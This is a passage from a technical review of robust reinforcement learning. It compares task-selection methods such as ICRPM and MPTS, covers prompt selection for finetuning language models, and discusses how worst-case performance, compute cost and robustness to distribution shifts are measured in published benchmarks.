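The tests covered three meta-reinforcement learning problems, with MAML as the base algorithm, and two domain randomisation problems. Each method had 10 runs on each problem. In the meta-reinforcement learning tests, the trainer chose 20 of 30 candidates in each of 500 iterations.

Wen and colleagues evaluated the predictors by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty matches the actual order and −1 if it is exactly reversed. In a correct ranking of five tasks, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.9, while swapping the hardest and the easiest lowers it to −0.6. ICRPM had a higher correlation than MPTS throughout training on all five problems, but Wen and colleagues report the values only as curves.

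The table gives returns on the worst 10% of tasks, with standard errors. Hard task mining is a baseline that fills half of each batch with the hardest tasks the agent has met so far.

| Method | HalfCheetah-Vel | Walker2d-Vel | Reacher-Pos | LunarLander | ErgoReacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −31.1 ± 5.4 | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| Evaluate-then-select | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | −26.5 ± 5.6 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
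| Group DRO | −206.4 ± 8.0 | −42.8 ± 16.6 | −30.7 ± 6.1 | 93.7 ± 38.0 | 70.2 ± 1.7 |
| Hard task mining | −194.8 ± 10.3 | −40.8 ± 21.3 | −28.9 ± 5.6 | 215.7 ± 17.9 | 72.6 ± 2.0 |
| MPTS | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| ICRPM | −180.2 ± 6.4 | −1.5 ± 7.2 | −27.8 ± 3.8 | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

ICRPM came first everywhere except Reacher-Pos, where evaluate-then-select was slightly ahead. It also had the best return on the worst half of tasks in all five problems. But its lead over MPTS is clearest in domain randomisation, where the agent doesn't adapt. If the runs are independent, the lead on the worst 10% of tasks is about three times its standard error on LunarLander and twice on ErgoReacher. On the three meta-reinforcement learning problems, including Walker2d-Vel with its apparently large gain, the lead is less than 1.5 times its standard error,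 so chance could explain it. ICRPM's results there varied much less between runs, though.

The paper shows mean returns only in plots. Wen and colleagues describe ICRPM's mean returns as competitive with those of the other methods, so its gains on the worst tasks probably didn't reduce its average return much. On sine curves, ICRPM had the lowest error both on average and on the worst 10% of tasks.

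Part of the difference between ICRPM and MPTS may come from how they select tasks. ICRPM ranks tasks only by predicted mean. In the MAML robot tests, the original MPTS weighted a prediction's uncertainty five times as heavily as its mean, and it added random tasks to each batch. Wen and colleagues say they replaced only the predictor, but they mention neither feature when they describe the selection rule. If the MPTS baseline kept these features, the two methods also differed in how they selected tasks.

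The extra computation is small. On Walker2d-Vel, ICRPM took 1.08 times as long as uniform sampling, about the same as MPTS.

### What produced the gain

Wen and colleagues ran their ablations on LunarLander, again with 10 runs each. ICRPM still beat MPTS when a plain feed-forward network of the same size replaced the Transformer. MPTS did worse than both versions of ICRPM even when it was given the same three-batch window, without the look-ahead training. So the gain doesn't depend on the Transformer, and reusing old data doesn't explain it.

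ICRPM also beat PDTS, both when it simply picked the hardest tasks and when it included a reward for variety. This is the only comparison with PDTS, and it doesn't cover meta-reinforcement learning. A window of 3 batches gave a better return on the worst 10% than windows of 1, 2 or 8, so Wen and colleagues used it in all the tests. The decay factor mattered less.

These ablations don't show that correcting the lag causes the improvement. The MPTS predictor trains by reconstructing the losses in the batch it has just read, so it can do well without learning to generalise to other tasks. ICRPM always trains on a different batch from the one it reads, which is closer to how the trainer uses the predictor. This difference alone could improve its rankings, even if the policy never changed. Training the network to predict half of a batch from the other half would help separate the two effects.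 So would varying the learning rate, since the theory implies that looking ahead should help more when updates are larger.

### Choosing prompts for language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem, or prompt, is a task, and running the agent means generating long answers, so predicting a prompt's difficulty can save computation here too. However, the goal is to raise average accuracy faster, so developers look for prompts that the model solves about half the time. This rule mostly avoids prompts that the model always fails, which a worst-case method would prioritise.

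The reason is the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In these tests, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the update favours those with above-average rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. If we ignore a small reward for correct formatting, this happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 50%, but about 43% of the time at 10% or 90%. The learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues also peaks at 50%.

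*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) adapted MPTS to this setting as MoPPS. Prompts are text and have no natural task vector, and MoPPS tracks each prompt's difficulty separately. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) criticises this design and proposes a predictor that shares information between prompts, with a reported speed-up of up to 2 times over uniform sampling. ICRPM also shares information between prompts. It represents each prompt by 1,024 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. These numbers change as the model trains.

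Wen and colleagues tested ICRPM on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps, each using 128 prompts from a set of 20,000. Training therefore used at most 12,800 different prompts, so a method that tracks each prompt separately would have no results for at least a third of the set.

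| Accuracy | Harder puzzles | Mixed puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Uniform sampling | 51.1% | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| PCL | 51.0% | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| GRESO | 53.8% | 73.8% | 63.8% |
| MoPPS | 52.9% | 73.9% | 63.4% |
| ICRPM | 55.7% | 75.1% | 65.4% |

ICRPM also learned faster and ranked prompts more accurately. ICRPM and uniform sampling each took about 11 hours on four A100 graphics cards, while GRESO, another prompt-selection method, took about 18. The paper gives no error bars or number of seeds for these accuracies, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence. It also doesn't report accuracy on the worst fraction of prompts. The higher accuracy on the harder puzzles is an average over a harder test set, so it doesn't show that selection improved the worst cases.

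Prompt curriculum learning (PCL) also favours prompts with a predicted success rate near 50%, as *Actor-Curator* (2026) explains, but it did no better here than uniform sampling. Choosing prompts of medium difficulty may therefore help little unless the difficulty predictions are accurate.

Other researchers have found that prompt difficulty changes during training. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) reports that a ranking made with the original model becomes less accurate as training continues, and re-ranks only the next batch to limit computation. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) models each prompt as moving between three states, defined by how fully the model solves it, and updates its estimate of that state even at steps where the model doesn't attempt the prompt.

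Even a perfect forecast of the success rate may not identify the most useful prompts. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) found that prompts with similar success rates can differ substantially in how much further training improves the model's performance on them. Adding a separate estimate of that improvement made existing selection methods more effective.

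## How worst-case performance is measured and compared

The worst case in a published result is the lowest return, or the largest regret, among the tasks tested. It is only an estimate of the worst case over the whole task family. If a policy fails on a rare kind of task that is missing from the test set, the reported figure will be better than the true worst case.

If hard tasks make up 1% of the distribution, a test set of $n$ random tasks has a $0.99^n$ chance of containing none of them. That is 82% for 20 tasks and 22% for 150. Training on random tasks carries the same risk. In the AdMRL experiments, MAML and PEARL could visit up to 150 tasks, and an agent that trains on 150 random tasks has a 22% chance of never seeing a hard one.

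| Random test tasks | Chance of missing a group that makes up 1% | Share of tasks that could be worse than the worst one tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 13.9% |
| 150 | 22% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

The last column gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the share of tasks with a lower return than the reported worst case, assuming that the tester knows each task's return exactly. After a test on 20 tasks, this limit is about one in seven.

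### How noise lowers the observed minimum

The tester estimates each task's return from a few runs, so the lowest estimate often comes from a task whose runs happened to go badly. Suppose 36 tasks all have a true return of 100, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will average about 79 with one run per task and about 96 with 25 runs per task. The same effect makes the largest observed regret too high.

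Averaging over a tail of tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the true returns of 1,000 tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50. The true average over the worst 5% is 794, but the 50 lowest estimates average 769. Rerunning those 50 tasks and using only the new results raises the average to 816, because some of the first estimates were low by chance. The first figure tends to be too low and the second too high, so publishing both would give a range for the true value. The second round would add 5% to the amount of testing.

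Noise can also favour one method over another. If two policies have the same expected return on every task, the one whose runs vary more will usually have the lower observed minimum. More training seeds do not correct this when each seed contributes its own minimum, because each minimum has the same bias.

A tail average also depends on few tasks. The worst 5% is 50 tasks in a test set of 1,000 and five in a test set of 100. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the average return on the worst 5% as precisely as the overall mean takes about six times as many test tasks.

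### What three published tests can support

The AdMRL tests use a fixed 6 by 6 grid of target velocities rather than a random sample, so the probabilities above don't apply. The grid can miss only those hard tasks that lie between its points. If it runs from edge to edge of the square from −3 to 3, neighbouring points are 1.2 apart, and no target is more than 0.85 from a grid point. If regret changed by at most 100 per unit of velocity, the true maximum would be at most 85 above the largest value on the grid. Difficulty probably changes gradually with a robot's target velocity, so the grid is reasonable evidence about the largest regret over the whole square.

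A grid isn't practical for the Cheetah tasks with 18 parameters, because six values of each parameter would make about 100 trillion tasks. Lin and colleagues instead drew 20 random tasks from the boundary of the 18-dimensional cube. Each task falls on one of the cube's 36 faces, so at least 16 faces had no test task. The sample had a 64% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of boundary tasks. The results support the claim that AdMRL had lower regret than random task selection on a sample of varied tasks, but they can't establish the largest regret over the cube.

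Greenberg and colleagues tested RoML on 1,000 tasks, so each figure for the worst 5% is based on 50 tasks. That is enough to support a claim about the worst 5%, especially with 30 training seeds, but not a claim about the single worst task. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the distribution. The figures also don't cover tasks outside the distribution from which the test tasks came.

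### Counting the full cost

AdMRL needed far less real experience than PEARL or MAML, but its published settings imply about 190 million simulated steps for 10 training tasks and 390 million for 20, more than either other method used in total. Saving real steps matters more on a physical robot, where they take time and wear out the machine. The "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, so a designer with the same simulator would gain less from the saving.

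A fair comparison includes every rollout the trainer uses to rank tasks, even those the agent never learns from. Plotting return against total rollouts, rather than policy updates, accounts for these extra rollouts.

Adaptation at test time adds steps for every new task. If training takes $C$ steps and adapting to each new task takes $A$, then $n$ tasks take $C + nA$ steps in total. Suppose one method trains for 2 million steps and adapts in 100,000, while another trains for 10 million and adapts in 1,000. The first takes fewer total steps for up to 80 tasks, and the second takes fewer for any larger number. With DiAMetR, the agent takes 100,000 steps to choose an Ant policy, but only once for each new test distribution rather than for every task.

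The ranking of methods can depend on whether training is measured in steps or computing time. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained methods based on PPO for 2 million steps and those based on SAC, another standard algorithm, for 1 million. On a two-legged robot, this took 0.8 hours for PPO and 1.6 hours for SAC. ATLA, a PPO-based method, trains its policy against an adversary that distorts what the agent observes. They trained it for its official budget of about 5 million steps, so any lead over plain PPO partly reflects 2.5 times as much training. In their tests on a humanoid robot and a robot arm, they matched the number of training interactions instead.

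Tuning can take more compute than the final training run. If a researcher tries 20 settings for a new method but runs the baseline only with its defaults, the new method gets 20 training runs and the baseline gets one. RoML's tests are fairer than most in this respect because RoML kept its base algorithm's settings, though PAIRED was not retuned for robots either.

Task information is harder to put on the same scale. AdMRL has access to the reward function at test time, RoML needs the probability density of each training task, and MPTS needs a task vector. A researcher can't convert this information into an equivalent number of rollouts, but can give the baselines the same information or withhold it from the new method.

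### Scoring adaptation after a shift

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of robustness holds only for the kinds of change that the researchers tested. They distinguish changes in the starting state, the agent's observations, how the software carries out the policy, the environment's dynamics and the reward. They also distinguish changes between training and testing from changes while the agent is learning.

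Their shift adaptation score measures how well an agent copes with a change. All performances lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

$Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average performance after the change, adjusted for the average before it. An agent whose performance stays at 0.5 throughout has a $Z_{\text{final}}$ of 0.5, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and stays there has a $Z_{\text{final}}$ of 0.38. $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the performance at the end of a test window of length $H$, and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the rise from the lowest point to the end. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time the agent takes to reach a chosen target, or $H$ if it never does.

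Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to DQN, A2C and PPO, three standard algorithms, in a gridworld. Training lasted 400 episodes, with a change after episode 250. The table gives averages over five runs.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
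| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Each algorithm ranked first on at least one kind of change, and PPO ranked first on changes to observations but last on changes to dynamics. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gap on dynamics is large, which supports the argument that success against one kind of change is weak evidence of success against another.

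The recovery target was a success rate of 0.9, but PPO averaged only 0.73 before the change, so it had to do better than before to count as recovered. Wibowo and colleagues also report each change's immediate effect separately from the score. However, their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. All the measured immediate effects were within that limit, even for changes that later caused large drops.

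These experiments include no robust meta-reinforcement-learning method, but Wibowo and colleagues classify DiAMetR's published tests, which changed goal locations and wind between training and testing. They count a moved goal as a change in the starting state, whereas DiAMetR generates new goals by changing the reward. A robustness claim therefore needs a description of what changed as well as the category of change.

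The score could suit meta-reinforcement learning if its window counted adaptation rollouts in a new task. It would still measure performance over time in one task, so a designer concerned with hard tasks would have to compute it for many tasks and report the lower tail of the scores.

### Comparing 17 robust algorithms

RobustRLlib provides a common interface to 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. None of the 17 is a meta-reinforcement-learning method, but two have related features. PLR-PVL adapts prioritised level replay to learned models of the environment, favouring models with a high positive value loss. ATLA-SA gives its policy a memory of 100 steps, which it can use to infer a lasting disturbance.

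Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms under 273 altered conditions. Their main comparison covered 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 conditions, such as weaker motors or stronger gravity, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. They paired episodes across methods, which removed some of the luck from comparisons between two methods. They rescaled each return so that 0 is a low reference return, often that of a random policy, and 100 is a good reference return.

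Under the mildest changes, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average than the standard ones. Under the most severe changes, the lead was 5.1 points, and both groups scored lower. These figures average over conditions and tasks, so they don't show which method has the best worst case. A tail score from the same data would use few conditions. For methods that learn by interacting with the environment, the worst 5% of the 110 conditions would be only five or six.

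The shift levels also mean different things for different methods. DR-SAC, which uses domain randomisation, trained on the walking robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. The mildest test level for those robots is a 10% change, which is at the edge of DR-SAC's training range but new to an ordinary agent. DR-SAC therefore has an advantage on the mildest tests that doesn't depend on coping with unfamiliar conditions.

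A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA was designed for distorted observations, but it led on both distorted observations and disturbed actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, ATLA-SA fell below half its normal score, as did the strongest algorithm that learns from fixed data.

A method can also achieve high returns while violating a constraint. In trials with a simulated robot arm, two methods opened a drawer 99.6% of the time. SPiDR kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of episodes, while the other method, based on domain randomisation, did so in none.

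### Repeated experiments and physical systems

*Fast and Robust*, a later paper by other researchers, tested RoML and plain PEARL again. RoML's gain on the worst 5% of tasks was 8 points on HalfCheetah-Body, the same as in the original test, and 79 points on HalfCheetah-Mass, compared with 71 originally. The later returns have standard errors of 35 to 59, so luck must have contributed to this close match. The repeat supports RoML's modest gains with PEARL but did not test its larger gains with VariBAD. By contrast, when Matsumoto and colleagues repeated the goal-reaching test on a plane, they found a much smaller bias than Mehta and colleagues had reported.

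The AdMRL and RoML experiments took place in simulators. Chen and colleagues also ran their policy in simulation, but they used measurements from a real two-armed robot to set some of the disturbances. The measured delay of 83 milliseconds corresponds to the second of their four levels, so the tests include conditions both milder and harsher than the robot's.

Wibowo and colleagues list two earlier studies that tested domain-randomised policies on a real rotary pendulum. In one, the pendulum carried an extra weight that the simulator did not model, and the researchers measured performance before and after further training.

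Testing for a rare worst case on hardware takes a long time. An evaluator needs 299 random tasks to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one from a group that makes up 1% of tasks. At ten 20-second runs per task, this would take almost 17 hours, not counting adaptation, resets or repairs.
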